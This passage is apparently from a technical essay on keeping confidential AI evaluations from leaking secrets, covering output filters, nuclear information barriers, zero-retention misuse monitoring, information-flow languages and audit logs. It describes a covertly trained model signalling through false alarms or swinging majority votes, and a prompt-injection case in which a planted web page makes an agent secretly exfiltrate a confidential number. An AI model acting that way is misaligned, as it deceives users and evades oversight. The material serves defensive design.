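Text formats are harder to control. JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, allows the three fields in any of six orders, with any number of spaces between them. It also lets 87.43 be written as 87.430 or 8.743e1. Most programs treat these variants as the same record, but a recipient who inspects the bytes can tell them apart, and the choice of order alone can carry 2.6 bits. A *canonical encoding* gives each value exactly one valid sequence of bytes. The number of possible messages then equals the number of possible records, so the parties can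 calculate the capacity from the schema.

Decimal numbers can also hide data. The usual 64-bit format reserves about nine quadrillion bit patterns for "not a number", the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero. A filter that rejects scores below 0 or above 100 would let all of these patterns through, because both comparisons are false for "not a number". If the filter then copied the value bit for bit, the field could carry up to 53 bits of hidden data. Storing the score as a whole number of hundredths avoids this.

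A four-byte format is easy to implement correctly by hand, but longer formats are not, and hand-written parsers have caused many security holes. In 2019 Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, presented EverParse, which generates a parser and serializer from a description of the format, along with machine-checked proofs about the generated code. One proof shows that the code never touches memory it shouldn't, and another that parsing a serialized value gives back the same value. A third shows that the encoding is canonical, meaning that each message has exactly one binary representation: if x and y are valid byte strings and parse(x) = parse(y), then x = y.

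The 2019 work defined 293 data types to cover all the message formats of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. By 2022, Microsoft had used a later version, EverParse3D, in the Windows kernel for a year. It handled nearly 100 kinds of message, mainly in the software that connects virtual machines to a network. That version also has a proof that the parser never reads the same piece of input twice. Without that guarantee, evaluation code that can still write to the memory the filter is reading could put a valid tier there for the check, then replace it before the filter copies it.

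In 2025, Ramananandro and colleagues extended the approach to CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON. General CBOR allows several encodings of the same value, so they proved that encodings are unique in a restricted version of it. Their tool takes a schema, rejects it if it is ambiguous, and otherwise generates verified code in C or Rust. Two parties could write most of an output rule as a schema of this kind and get the parser with little extra work. They would still have to judge whether the rule was wise, because EverParse would correctly parse a 200-character note even if someone had chosen its characters to hide information.

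### Red light, green light

Nuclear inspectors have worked on keeping outputs very small since the 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead. A full measurement of the container's radiation would confirm this but could also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. An *information barrier* takes the measurement inside a closed box, compares it with agreed thresholds, and shows only a red or a green light.

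The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed the idea under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The box would check whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes matched weapons-grade material, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. Three lights, one for each check, can together reveal up to three bits, while a single light that turns green only if all three checks pass reveals at most one.

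Britain and Norway began building a device of this sort together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it get them, so a leak of design information could have put both countries in breach of the treaty.

A single light is easy to fake. The host could wire it to turn green every time, and an inspector who sees nothing else could not tell. Inspectors therefore want to test the box on unclassified radioactive sources for which everyone knows the correct answer. They can also ask for several identical boxes, pick one at random for the inspection and take another apart.

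The log2 N bound limits how much of the secret can leak, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. In an enclave, the attestation report has to provide evidence that the agreed program produced the bit, so the second view still needs much of the first. An AI evaluation could also borrow the test with known sources by first running a public model known to have a dangerous ability and checking that the model fails.

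### A category and a severity

A commercial system from 2026 applies the same idea to AI conversations, a much messier subject than plutonium. Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps neither a business customer's prompts nor the model's answers after processing a request, so its automated safety checks could look at only one exchange at a time. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example of two conversations that suggest an attack only when read together. In one, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in the other, the same person asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

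OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related conversations. The text stays either on storage the customer controls or on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets its category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. If there were 16 categories and four severity levels, for example, an alert would carry 6 bits. The true figure would be somewhat higher because the alert's timing also carries information.

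OpenAI published a white paper, *Private Safety Processing Overview*, on 22 September. According to Shiina and colleagues, the system it describes restricts each review to predefined, bounded signals but leaves open how much repeated reviews could reveal together. They also object more generally to relying on restricted formats, because even a limited output contains information derived from the user's data and may reveal more than intended.

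The limit on what OpenAI sees has exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, whatever the customer's privacy arrangement. US law requires it to report such material. OpenAI may also withdraw Zero Data Retention from particular customers, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It may then keep flagged conversations and let its staff read them. A business customer may accept those terms, but a rival government could hardly agree to an output rule that the other side may suspend.

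In late November, OpenAI began testing a companion product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) that the product uses confidential computing, the industry's name for enclave technology, to isolate customers' data while the model runs.

### Too little to act on

OpenAI can't tell from an alert that reads only "cyberattack, severe" whether it has found a criminal or a security firm testing a client's defences. Anthropic took the opposite approach to the same problem and required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected customers to dislike this requirement but considered it essential for catching attacks spread over several requests.

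The usual reply is that someone else still has the details. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes this point in a report by the Chinese trade site CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In his account, Anthropic wanted enough material to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wants to keep only the alert and leave the case material with the customer. Gogia thinks the design is workable because security teams have relied on derived signals for a generation, but he sees checking those signals as the hard part. A customer who thinks an alert is wrong can look up the conversations and choose to show them to OpenAI.

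This works well if the culprit is an employee or an intruder using the customer's account, but much less well if the culprit is the customer itself. That customer receives the full alert, learns how it was detected, and can decline to share anything. OpenAI can still cut off its access, but must base that decision on two values. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges in the outline of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

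Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In September it announced a scheme that keeps business customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. According to 凤凰网, automated monitoring sends its findings straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read them. Neither company now seems to think its staff always need to see the text to catch misuse.

In a model evaluation, the loss of detail affects both the evaluator and the developer. Trask and colleagues describe how AVERI's staff could read Gemini's answers and see how the model had failed. With a one-bit output, software inside the enclave would have had to grade the answers. A developer whose model failed would not know what to fix, or whether the grading was sound.

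The auditor-in-a-box design includes an appeals process for false alarms. Its designers argue that if an alarm is false, some evidence must exist that would show it, and the accused party has every reason to produce it. That party can submit more context or propose another question whose answer would clear it. The enclave evaluates either one under instructions that both sides have signed, so the evidence stays secret. The designers think this would let them make the detector more sensitive, because a false alarm would do less damage. But each appeal returns another yes or no, which the parties have to add to their count of the enclave's output. The process also assumes that the enclave can get the missing evidence, some of which may be in systems it can't reach.

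### When the false alarm is the message

A yes or no can also answer a question that nobody agreed to. Suppose the company that supplied the model in the box has secretly trained it to find out whether the audited laboratory uses a certain training technique. The model reports a violation that never happened if the laboratory uses the technique, and otherwise reports that all is well. The laboratory can appeal a false report and win, but the supplier has already learned whether it uses the technique, from a leak of exactly one bit, which the bound allows.

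The parties can reduce this risk by using a model with public weights, which both can examine, but the laboratory can then practise on its own copy. Keeping the weights secret makes such practice much harder, but then somebody has to trust the model's maker.

One proposed solution is to use five models from five companies in five countries and release only the majority answer. The idea is that at least three of the five would have to collude to send a hidden signal.

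That is slightly too optimistic, because the fifth model decides alone whenever the four honest models split two against two. If each honest model makes a mistake one time in ten, independently of the others, the four split evenly in about 5% of runs (6 × 0.1² × 0.9²). A single dishonest model could send its false alarm in those runs and almost never in the rest, which makes the signal poor but usable. The true figure could well be higher, because models trained on much the same text tend to make the same mistakes. A company that supplied one of the models and some of the data could even prepare borderline cases so that the honest models would split and its own model would decide.

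## The third view: write the release rule into the programming language

A filter that checks only the form of a verdict can't determine which question the verdict answers. On the third view, the parties should write a short policy stating what each field may be computed from, and use a programming language whose compiler rejects any program that could release more than the policy allows. Reviewers would read the policy and rely on the compiler to check the rest of the program.

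These languages give every variable a *label*, such as "secret" for the test questions and "public" for the record that leaves the enclave. The programmer labels the inputs, and the compiler works out the labels of whatever the program computes from them. A secret number plus a public one is secret, and the compiler rejects any program that copies a secret value into a public variable. It would have rejected the faulty filter that checked a rounded score and then released the original text, because the filter would have been allowed to release only the rounded number.

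A secret can also leak without anyone copying it:

```
if question_mentions_anthrax then verdict := pass
else verdict := fail
```

Both lines assign a fixed word, but the verdict reveals the topic of the question. The compiler therefore also labels each point in the program. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, that label is "secret", and the compiler rejects any assignment to a public variable.

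### Why a verdict breaks the strictest rule

A program that passes all these checks has *noninterference*, meaning that changing the secret inputs never changes the public outputs. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, define it by comparing two runs of the same program. Let M1 and M2 be two possible memories, each giving a value to every variable, and write M1 =L M2 if they agree on all the public variables. The program turns M1 into M1′ and M2 into M2′. It has noninterference if, for every M1 and M2,

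M1 =L M2 implies M1′ =L M2′

No useful evaluation can meet this condition. Two starting memories can agree on the public variables but hold different models, one that passes the test and one that fails. The verdicts then differ, which violates the condition. A program could satisfy it only by giving every model the same verdict.

The definition also compares only runs that finish, and it doesn't account for how long they take. It would allow a program that runs forever whenever a question mentions anthrax and otherwise gives every model the same verdict. Labels therefore don't remove the need for the second view's exit filter, which releases output at a fixed time.

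### What, who, where and when

Since some information has to leave, these languages allow *declassification*, a deliberate exception that lets chosen information out. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the rules for such exceptions along four dimensions. For the example record, they might look like this:

| Dimension | What the rule controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What | which information may leave | the score is the average of the grades, rounded to 0.01 |
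| Who | who can influence the release | neither party can change the pass mark alone |
| Where | which part of the program may release it | only the filter's last statement writes to the record |
| When | at what point it may leave | the verdict leaves only after the last question has a grade |

A rule on one dimension can leave a gap on another. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a shop that may log at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, four purchases reveal all sixteen. A rule that let the note quote ten characters of a test question would be fairly safe for one run, but a developer who could pick the characters could read the whole question over a series of runs.

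### Releasing an average and nothing else

In 2003 Sabelfeld and Myers proposed *delimited release*, a rule for the "what" dimension. To allow an expression's value to leave, the programmer writes the expression inside declassify( ). This marker has no effect when the program runs. The marked expressions are the policy that a reviewer has to read.

Suppose the marked expressions are e1 to en. The program satisfies delimited release if, for every M1 and M2,

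M1 =L M2, and each ei has the same value in M1 as in M2, together imply M1′ =L M2′

If every listed expression has the same value under two sets of secrets, an observer must not be able to tell from the output which set was used. When no expressions are listed, this condition is the same as noninterference.

Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate this with the average of some salaries. With two test scores, s1 and s2, the honest program has one line:

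```
average := declassify((s1 + s2) / 2)
```

Scores of 60 and 80 have the same average as scores of 70 and 70, and the program outputs 70 in both cases. It passes. Now let q be a number that encodes part of a secret test question, and add two lines:

```
s1 := q
s2 := q
average := declassify((s1 + s2) / 2)
```

The release statement has not changed, so a reviewer who read only that line would see an ordinary average. Suppose two memories both have scores of 60 and 80, but q is 7 in one and 8 in the other. The definition uses the values at the start of the program, so the listed average is 70 in both. The outputs differ, 7 in one and 8 in the other, so the program fails. A filter that only checked for a number between 0 and 100 would release either output.

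The compiler can catch this without trying any numbers. It lists the variables the program changes and the variables that appear inside declassify( ). It rejects the program if a variable on the second list changes before the release. Here s1 and s2 are on both lists. Sabelfeld and Myers prove that every program their checker accepts satisfies delimited release. The checker also rejects some harmless programs, such as one that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then releases the result. The programmer has to rewrite that program so the parity appears inside declassify( ).

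The same check stops a subtler attack. Suppose the rule allows one comparison, whether the score is at least the pass mark. A loop that repeated the comparison with fourteen well-chosen pass marks could find the exact score, because fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16,384 values and the score has only 10,001 possible values. The compiler rejects the loop because it changes the pass mark, which appears inside the marker. However, the compiler checks only one program at a time. Fourteen separate runs with different pass marks would each follow the rule, so the parties have to count the runs themselves.

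Delimited release also has a gap that matters for attested evaluations, which often publish a hash of the test questions. Suppose the parties list that hash as a permitted expression. Two different sets of questions almost never have the same hash, so two memories that agree on the hash almost certainly contain the same questions. A program that printed the questions in full would therefore satisfy the definition. Sabelfeld and Sands point out this problem for hashing and encryption in general. The 2003 checker is stricter than the definition and would still reject a program that copies the questions into a public variable, but another checker built on the same definition might accept it.

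The parties also have to agree on what the marker means. Lux and Mantel (2009) found that approaches with similar-looking notation differ significantly in meaning. One difference is whether "the average of s1 and s2" refers to the values at the start of the program or at the moment of release. If it refers to the values at the moment of release, the program that overwrites the scores follows the rule.

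The 2003 definition has a single policy, but two rivals would each have their own. *Decentralized Delimited Release* (Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld) lets each party list the expressions it is willing to release, and information leaves only if all its owners agree. If the developer lists only the average and the evaluator lists the average and every separate grade, only the average may leave. The system enforces this by blocking forbidden steps while the program runs, but it also blocks some safe runs. The prototype handles a small part of JavaScript.

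### Keeping the other party from steering the release

Even a perfect list of expressions doesn't restrict who controls the release. A program might release this year's score when a switch is on and last year's when it is off. If both scores are on the list, delimited release accepts the program no matter who sets the switch.

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed *robust declassification* in 2001 to deal with this. A later paper, by Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explains it with a program of one line:

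```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker could control whether z is released by changing x, or control what is released by copying another secret into z. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither. More exactly, it is robust if, for any two memories and any two attacks a and b, an attacker who can't tell the memories apart using a can't tell them apart using b either. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches, so the parties need to study only what the program releases when nobody attacks it.

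The compiler enforces this with a second kind of label, for *integrity*, which records whether an untrusted party could have influenced a value. The compiler permits a release only if the data and every condition leading to the release are trusted. The developer and the evaluator each count the other as untrusted, so neither may influence how the other's secrets are released.

Taken literally, that would rule out most evaluations, because the evaluator's questions and grading have to affect the result. The usual solution is *endorsement*, a statement in the program that an untrusted value may now count as trusted. Myers and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for programs that use it. They treat an endorsed value as if it could have been anything, so the guarantee covers the rest of the program but not the effect of that value. If the program endorses a pass mark supplied by the evaluator,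 the parties still have to consider what a badly chosen pass mark would reveal.

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) uses a sealed-bid auction to show that endorsement creates a problem of its own. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust. Alice's bid carries a label that forbids its release without the consent of both bidders. The auctioneer endorses her bid, so that she can't change it later, and broadcasts it in protected form. Bob's program can't reveal the bid to Bob, but it can add 1 to it and submit the result as his own. The auctioneer endorses that bid too, then opens both, and Bob wins by 1. Earlier languages with declassification and endorsement accept this program.

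Cecchetti and colleagues add *transparent endorsement*, a rule that lets a program endorse a value only if the party that supplied the value could have read everything that went into it. Bob could not read Alice's bid, so the auctioneer may not endorse a bid from Bob that might depend on hers. Robust declassification and transparent endorsement together give *nonmalleable information flow*. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn an encrypted message into a related one without being able to read it.

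An evaluation could have the same flaw. Suppose a developer has to predict its model's score in advance, and the record shows only whether the prediction was right. If the developer's code inside the enclave can read the real score before it fills in the prediction, it can copy the score and always be right. Ordinary secrecy labels would allow this, since the score only moves from one secret variable to another. Under the 2017 rule the program would not compile, because the developer itself could not have read the score when it made its prediction. Cecchetti and colleagues proved that their small core language enforces the rule, and built a version as a library for Haskell, a language with an unusually strict type system.

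### Languages for enclaves

Most of this theory assumes a computer that keeps secret variables secret. With an enclave, the compiler also has to keep secret data and the code that handles it inside the enclave. In 2016 Anitha Gollamudi and Stephen Chong published a formal framework for this, with delimited release as the policy. In 2019, with Owen Arden, they presented DFLATE, a small formal language for programs spread over several machines with enclaves. It guarantees more about secrecy than about integrity, because a hostile operator can't read an enclave's contents but can hold back or reorder its messages.

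*HasTEE* (Sarkar, Krook and colleagues, 2023) implements the idea as a Haskell library, without changes to the compiler. A value of type Enclave lives inside the enclave, and a value of type Client lives outside. In the paper's password checker example, the password is an Enclave value, the guess comes from outside, and the comparison runs inside. Results can leave only through a function called gateway. Code inside the enclave can't write to the screen or the network, because the Enclave type offers only a limited set of input and output operations.

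HasTEE's noninterference claim covers only programs that never call gateway, and so never release a result. With gateway, a programmer can release any value that the program can convert to bytes. If a sensitive type, such as a private key, has no such conversion, the key itself stays in the enclave, but a number computed from it can still leave. Sarkar and colleagues state that their three case studies satisfy delimited release, but they leave automatic enforcement to future work. HasTEE is therefore useful for locating releases, but reviewers still have to judge each one themselves.

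Few evaluation programs are written in Haskell. *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (Nuzzo, Dodson and colleagues, 2026) instead targets LLVM's intermediate code, a low-level form that compilers for C, C++, Rust and other languages can produce. The programmer labels a few sensitive values. One tool infers the remaining labels, and a second splits the program into a part for an Intel enclave and a part for the ordinary machine. The paper's formal model also stops pointer arithmetic from crossing between secret and public memory, since a stray pointer in C can otherwise read a secret regardless of labels.

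They tested the tools on thirteen programs. The largest was OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library with about 426,000 instructions. The programmer's labels directly marked 0.03% of those instructions as private. The second tool can keep the enclave small or reduce the number of crossings between the two parts, which take time. For OpenSSL, minimising the crossings cut them from 393 to 187. For an AI evaluation that runs in a protected virtual machine, the inferred labels are more useful than the splitting, because the whole program is already inside.

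The guarantee for programs that declassify is *gradual release*, which means that an observer can't tell two runs apart if they release the same values through their declassify statements. This controls where a program releases information but not which information it releases. The program that overwrites two scores with part of a test question would pass, because everything it reveals goes through a declassify statement. So the September 2026 tools handle far larger programs than the 2003 checker but would miss that checker's standard example of an attack. *Localized Delimited Release*, by Askarov and Sabelfeld, gives a definition that covers both where and what, and it would be the better choice for an output rule.

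### Checking ordinary Rust

Rust is a mainstream language whose compiler already tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data. Several projects use this to follow private data without inventing a new language. The programmer wraps private values in special types and opens them only within marked blocks of code. Two such systems, Cocoon and Carapace, restrict what happens inside a block but don't automatically check the functions it calls. Sesame, which Kinan Dak Albab and colleagues presented in 2024, adds a tool that inspects those functions.

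Shiina and colleagues built on Sesame's approach for CORDE, a system for AI agents that run in enclaves but sometimes have to contact outside services. CORDE wraps everything that comes from a user in a type called UserValue, which the rest of the program can't open. To send data out, the program must convert it into another type, DeclaredValue, which it can do only after CORDE has recorded the disclosure in a log that the user can inspect. The functions that send data accept only a DeclaredValue, and they check that the recipient matches the recorded one. Each DeclaredValue allows only one release, because Rust's ownership rules prevent the program from using it twice.

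Inside a marked block, the program can handle a user's data as ordinary text and numbers, and CORDE rewraps whatever comes out of the block. This includes a constant that the program chose because of something in the user's message, so the anthrax example would not get through. A function called inside the block could still write the data to a file, so a separate checker follows every call through the program and its libraries and rejects any write to the outside that it can't account for.

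The programmers had to mark six blocks in a working agent, with 184 lines in total, 174 of them in the main loop. The checker followed the calls through 41,622 statements of the compiler's intermediate code. About three quarters were in Rust's standard library, and fewer than 5% came from the agent's own code and CORDE's library. All six blocks passed, and Shiina and colleagues did not have to modify the agent framework. The check took 457 seconds on average and used less than a gigabyte of memory, so a rival could easily repeat it after every update.

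CORDE's rule allows any content to leave once the log contains it, so it is not an output rule. But the same types could enforce one. The send function would accept only a value of type ApprovedRecord, and only one short function, which computes the verdict and the score as the parties agreed, could create such a value. The checker would then look for any other way for data to leave.

### What the labels cost and what they miss

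Programmers have long complained that labelling takes too much work. According to *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice*, a set of lecture slides, the largest program in any such language by 2005 had about 4,500 lines. Askarov and Sabelfeld wrote it in Jif, a version of Java with labels, to let players who don't trust each other play poker over a network without a dealer. Compilers also reject some safe programs, which programmers then have to change. In *A New Enforcement on Declassification with Reachability Analysis*, Sun, Tang and Chen (2011) reduced these false alarms with a tool that searches for a forbidden difference between two runs, but comparing runs increases the number of states to search.

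This complaint is now much weaker. CORDE's checker reused an existing framework unchanged, and the tools for OpenSSL inferred almost all the labels. Sarkar and colleagues had to change five lines of an encryption library to make it fit HasTEE's restrictions. Two rivals would also need to label only the code between the secrets and the record, which is much less than a whole application.

The exceptions are a more serious problem. The poker program needed fourteen declassification points, including ones for encrypted cards and for the keys that players reveal at the end to prove they did not cheat. At each point the compiler allows the release, and a person has to decide whether it is right. Proofs in this field also tend not to cover declassification. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016) gave a machine-checked proof of noninterference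 for a model of a computer that tracks labels in hardware, but the model left out declassification.

The standard reply is that exceptions in the program text are easy to find, because a reviewer can search for the word "declassify" and read fourteen lines instead of 4,500. As the overwritten scores show, reading those lines is enough only if the checker also controls what happens to the data before it reaches them. A release filter should need fewer exceptions than a poker game, since a record with a verdict, a tier and a score could leave through a single statement. The note is harder to protect. If the rule defines it as "whatever text the evaluation code wrote", the compiler will accept a note that contains a test question. Labels can protect the note only if the rule specifies how to compute it, for example by choosing from twenty agreed sentences.

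Labels add fairly little to the four-byte filter itself, because the parties can already test it exhaustively. They are more useful for the code just before the filter, which collects grades, handles errors and computes the result. That code has access to the secrets and is often too long for a rival to review line by line. CORDE's agent loop is roughly this kind of code and about this long.

The largest gap is the inference engine, the software that runs the model. CORDE uses vLLM, which is not written in Rust, and trusts it to keep users' data apart and to send nothing outside. CORDE's checker also trusts the code that calls the model, the code that identifies users, and the connections to the log and to outside tools. It doesn't cover leaks through timing or crashes, or analyse how simultaneous requests might affect each other. HasTEE has a similar gap lower in the software stack, since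 it needs Haskell's runtime and a compatibility layer of 57,000 lines inside the enclave.

Better tools would not entirely remove this gap, because it comes partly from the rule itself. Delimited release defines what may leave in terms of the original secrets, here the model's weights and the test questions. The permitted expression is therefore the average grade of the model's answers to those questions. Evaluating it means running the model, so the "short policy" would contain the whole inference engine. The parties can keep the policy short by treating the finished grades as the secret inputs and checking only what happens afterwards, but then the compiler guarantees nothing about how the grades were produced.

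Combining this view with the second can limit the damage. Suppose the engine has no network access, the test has 500 questions, and each grade is either right or wrong. The checked code takes the 500 grades and releases only their average. A dishonest engine could still choose how many answers to get right, which gives 501 possible scores, or about 9 bits, compared with the 13.3 bits that the score field alone would allow. The developer would also have to accept a score determined by the smuggled message. Machine-checked proofs about whole programs could shrink the unchecked part further, but with much more effort. Neither method stops a model from sending a message through a false alarm, because the rule allows a "fail".

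## The fourth view: record and inspect every release

Supporters of the fourth view accept that every useful output reveals something about the secrets used to produce it. They want an exact record of each release that the party whose data it concerns can inspect. Shiina and colleagues trace the idea to research from 2007 and 2008, some of it on electronic health records, that proposed letting people use data but requiring them to justify that use afterwards.

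### Confine or declare

CORDE, the system whose static checker follows private data through ordinary Rust code, is the most developed version of this view for AI. Its principle is *confine or declare*. Anything derived from a user's data, including summaries, search queries and fault diagnoses, stays inside the enclave unless the system first declares it. Declaring data means writing its exact contents, its recipient and a reason in a log that the user can read.

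In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a user gave an AI agent a made-up confidential reference number, told it not to send the number to outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained planted instructions to open a second web address with the number in it and not to mention doing so. The agent followed them and replied only that the café was open from 7 to 7. The reply gave no cause for suspicion, but the log contained the full second request, including the number.

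The user could then complain without repeating the secret. The provider received a summary with the number blanked out and started another AI agent inside the enclave. This agent read the saved conversation and traced the leak to the web page's reply. Its report also had to go through the log before the provider could see it. The agent left the number out of the report only because it followed an instruction to do so, and no filter would have stopped it from including the number.

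Each release follows the same order:

1. The enclave sends the log the exact data, the recipient and the reason.
2. The log stores the record and confirms that it has done so.
3. The enclave sends the data to that recipient.

If the confirmation never arrives, the data stays inside the enclave. If the enclave sent the data before recording the release, a crash between the two steps would leave the release with no record, and a dishonest operator could cause such a crash on purpose.

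The log runs in its own enclave and is append-only, so a reader's checks fail if anyone has changed or removed an old record. Each user's records are numbered consecutively. When a user asks for their records, the log signs the latest record's number together with a random value that the user has just supplied. If that number is 40, the user checks that all 40 records are there.

A provider could still cheat by running two logs, sending the records to one and showing users the other, which would be genuine but incomplete. To prevent this, the log's enclave creates a key pair when it starts, and the public key identifies the log. Before sending any data, the user checks which log the AI enclave is bound to. The user later verifies the records with the same key, so records from a different log fail the check. Saved conversations need similar protection, because the provider could otherwise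 reopen a conversation in an enclave that reports to another log. The log holds the key to these conversations and gives it only to an enclave that has the expected measurement and is bound to that same log.

Shiina and colleagues measured how much recording slowed an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do multi-step tasks with imitation versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Every call to a service left the enclave and needed a record. Over 723 tasks, recording raised the average time per task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. A task made about 18 calls, and each record took 43 milliseconds. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, with or without the log.

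They also recorded the requests at the receiving end. All 13,402 matched the log one to one, including the arguments of each call. This is good evidence that the log is complete when the software works as intended, but weaker evidence that an attacker couldn't get around it, since nobody in that test was trying to. In separate tests, they made the log fail on purpose and confirmed that the corresponding requests did not go out. They don't present these results as a formal proof.

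### People at the exit

CORDE's users read the record after the data has left, whereas the older practice is to have people read an output before it leaves. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on private health data, lets researchers take out summary tables and graphs but never see the raw records. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), two trained checkers, who can't see the raw records either, mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. The file leaves only when both approve it. Most checks take under 30 minutes, and most requests get through review in less than a week.

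The checkers look for known kinds of accidental disclosure. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) describes one called *differencing*, in which two results that are harmless separately reveal a secret together. If the 16 people in a village earn £49,125 on average, and the average without the top earner is £32,400, the top earner must make £300,000. Test scores can leak information in the same way. If a model scores 80.00% on 500 questions and 79.96% after somebody removes one question, it must have answered that question correctly, because otherwise the second score would be 80.16%. A reviewer can notice this only by comparing the two results, so even review before release needs a record of earlier releases.

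Other risks are not visible in the result. An average may look safe because it covers many people, even though one very rich person accounts for most of it. Ritchie notes that a checker cannot tell this from the statistic alone. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a model's score of 87.43 can see that it is within the range and ask how many questions it covers, but cannot tell from the number whether the program added 0.03 to send a message.

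A short text gives a reviewer more information to judge by. The evaluator's staff would recognise a test question copied into the note, but the developer's staff would not, because they have never seen the questions. Neither would be likely to notice a message hidden in the choice between two ordinary words. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a second person check every output, but reports that few guidelines exist for checking text and other qualitative results.

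These services also assume that researchers are honest. Ritchie's guide makes no allowance for someone who falsifies a result to smuggle data out, partly because "it probably can't be detected". The other reason is that the service should have vetted everyone it admits, but rivals can't vet each other in that way.

Reviewers can also hold back too much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*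 (2026) had already explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. These reasons are plausible, but a reader can't judge them without seeing what Anthropic removed. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

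Another drawback of review before release is that, between rivals, it lets each side veto a result after seeing it. A developer's reviewer who sees "fail" has a strong incentive to find a problem with the record. The Google pilot avoided this by having both parties approve everything in advance. A log fits that arrangement better than a reviewer because a log can't hold up an unwelcome result.

### When the other party is a state

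CORDE depends on assumptions about the provider's motives. The provider could declare an encrypted message that only it can read, or hide one in ordinary text. Shiina and colleagues assume that it won't, because the records remain "for later scrutiny, even if users do not recognize the encoding". They also assume that it won't tamper with the log if users would see an error.

For a company with many customers, this is reasonable. Let G be what the cheat gains from a secret, L what it loses if someone proves the theft, and p the chance of that happening. Cheating pays if

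G > p × L

One user's conversation is worth little to a cloud provider, but a proven theft could drive away thousands of customers, so even a small p may deter the provider from stealing it.

A state may face very different values. Another country's test questions about weapons could be worth a great deal to it. Its losses may be modest if it can deny the charge, or if the other country needs the treaty too much to leave. It can also reduce p by making the hidden message look like an ordinary score or sentence. Keeping the record for decades adds little if it continues to look innocent. But p doesn't fall quite to zero, since a defector might one day reveal how to decode the messages, and the old records would then show exactly what had leaked.

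But proof would probably come too late to limit the damage. The café user could ask for a new reference number. A government could replace leaked test questions, but it couldn't make a rival forget what the questions showed about the government's knowledge of weapons.

Another problem is that in CORDE the provider runs the log. If crashes destroy enough of the log's protected memory, nobody can authenticate as that log again. Users who ask for their records then get an error and may be unable to tell whether the cause was an accident, so a state that wanted old records to disappear could cut the power and blame a fault.

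Two governments could fix this more easily than CORDE's users could. Shiina and colleagues considered sending each record straight to the user and waiting for an acknowledgement, but decided against it because users are often offline and shouldn't have to run a server around the clock. A government could easily run one. The enclave could wait until a server on each side confirmed that it held a copy. The copy would have to stay encrypted until after the release, because otherwise either side could read the result and refuse to confirm.

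When the parties are rivals, it is also less clear who should be allowed to read the log. CORDE handles one user's data at a time and doesn't consider results that combine several users' data. An evaluation score depends on both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions, so it concerns both parties. If both governments receive the same record anyway, a shared log reveals nothing new. But in the Google pilot, only AVERI received the model's answers. If Google had been able to read the log, it would have seen those answers and could have guessed many of the questions from them. The parties would have to seal such records and agree on an inspector who could open them in a dispute.

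### A log behind a strict filter

The usual answer to these objections is that a log should support a strict filter, not replace it. Shiina and colleagues describe CORDE as complementary to limits on output. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, which combines the two. GAAP needs the user's permission before it discloses a private item, and it logs the item, the recipient, the time and the exact form in which the item left. If the log is incomplete, perhaps because the user uploaded a file by hand, GAAP may give the user poorer information about indirect disclosures, but it still won't disclose anything without permission. Rivals also need the filter to work independently of the log, so that a gap in the log doesn't weaken it.

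The log mainly helps a strict filter by providing a reliable count of runs. A record containing only a whole-number score carries at most 6.7 bits, but 52 weekly records can carry 346 bits, roughly a few sentences of compressed English. A filter that examines one record at a time can't detect this buildup. With numbered records, neither party can run extra tests unnoticed, and they can agree on a yearly total at which the enclave stops.

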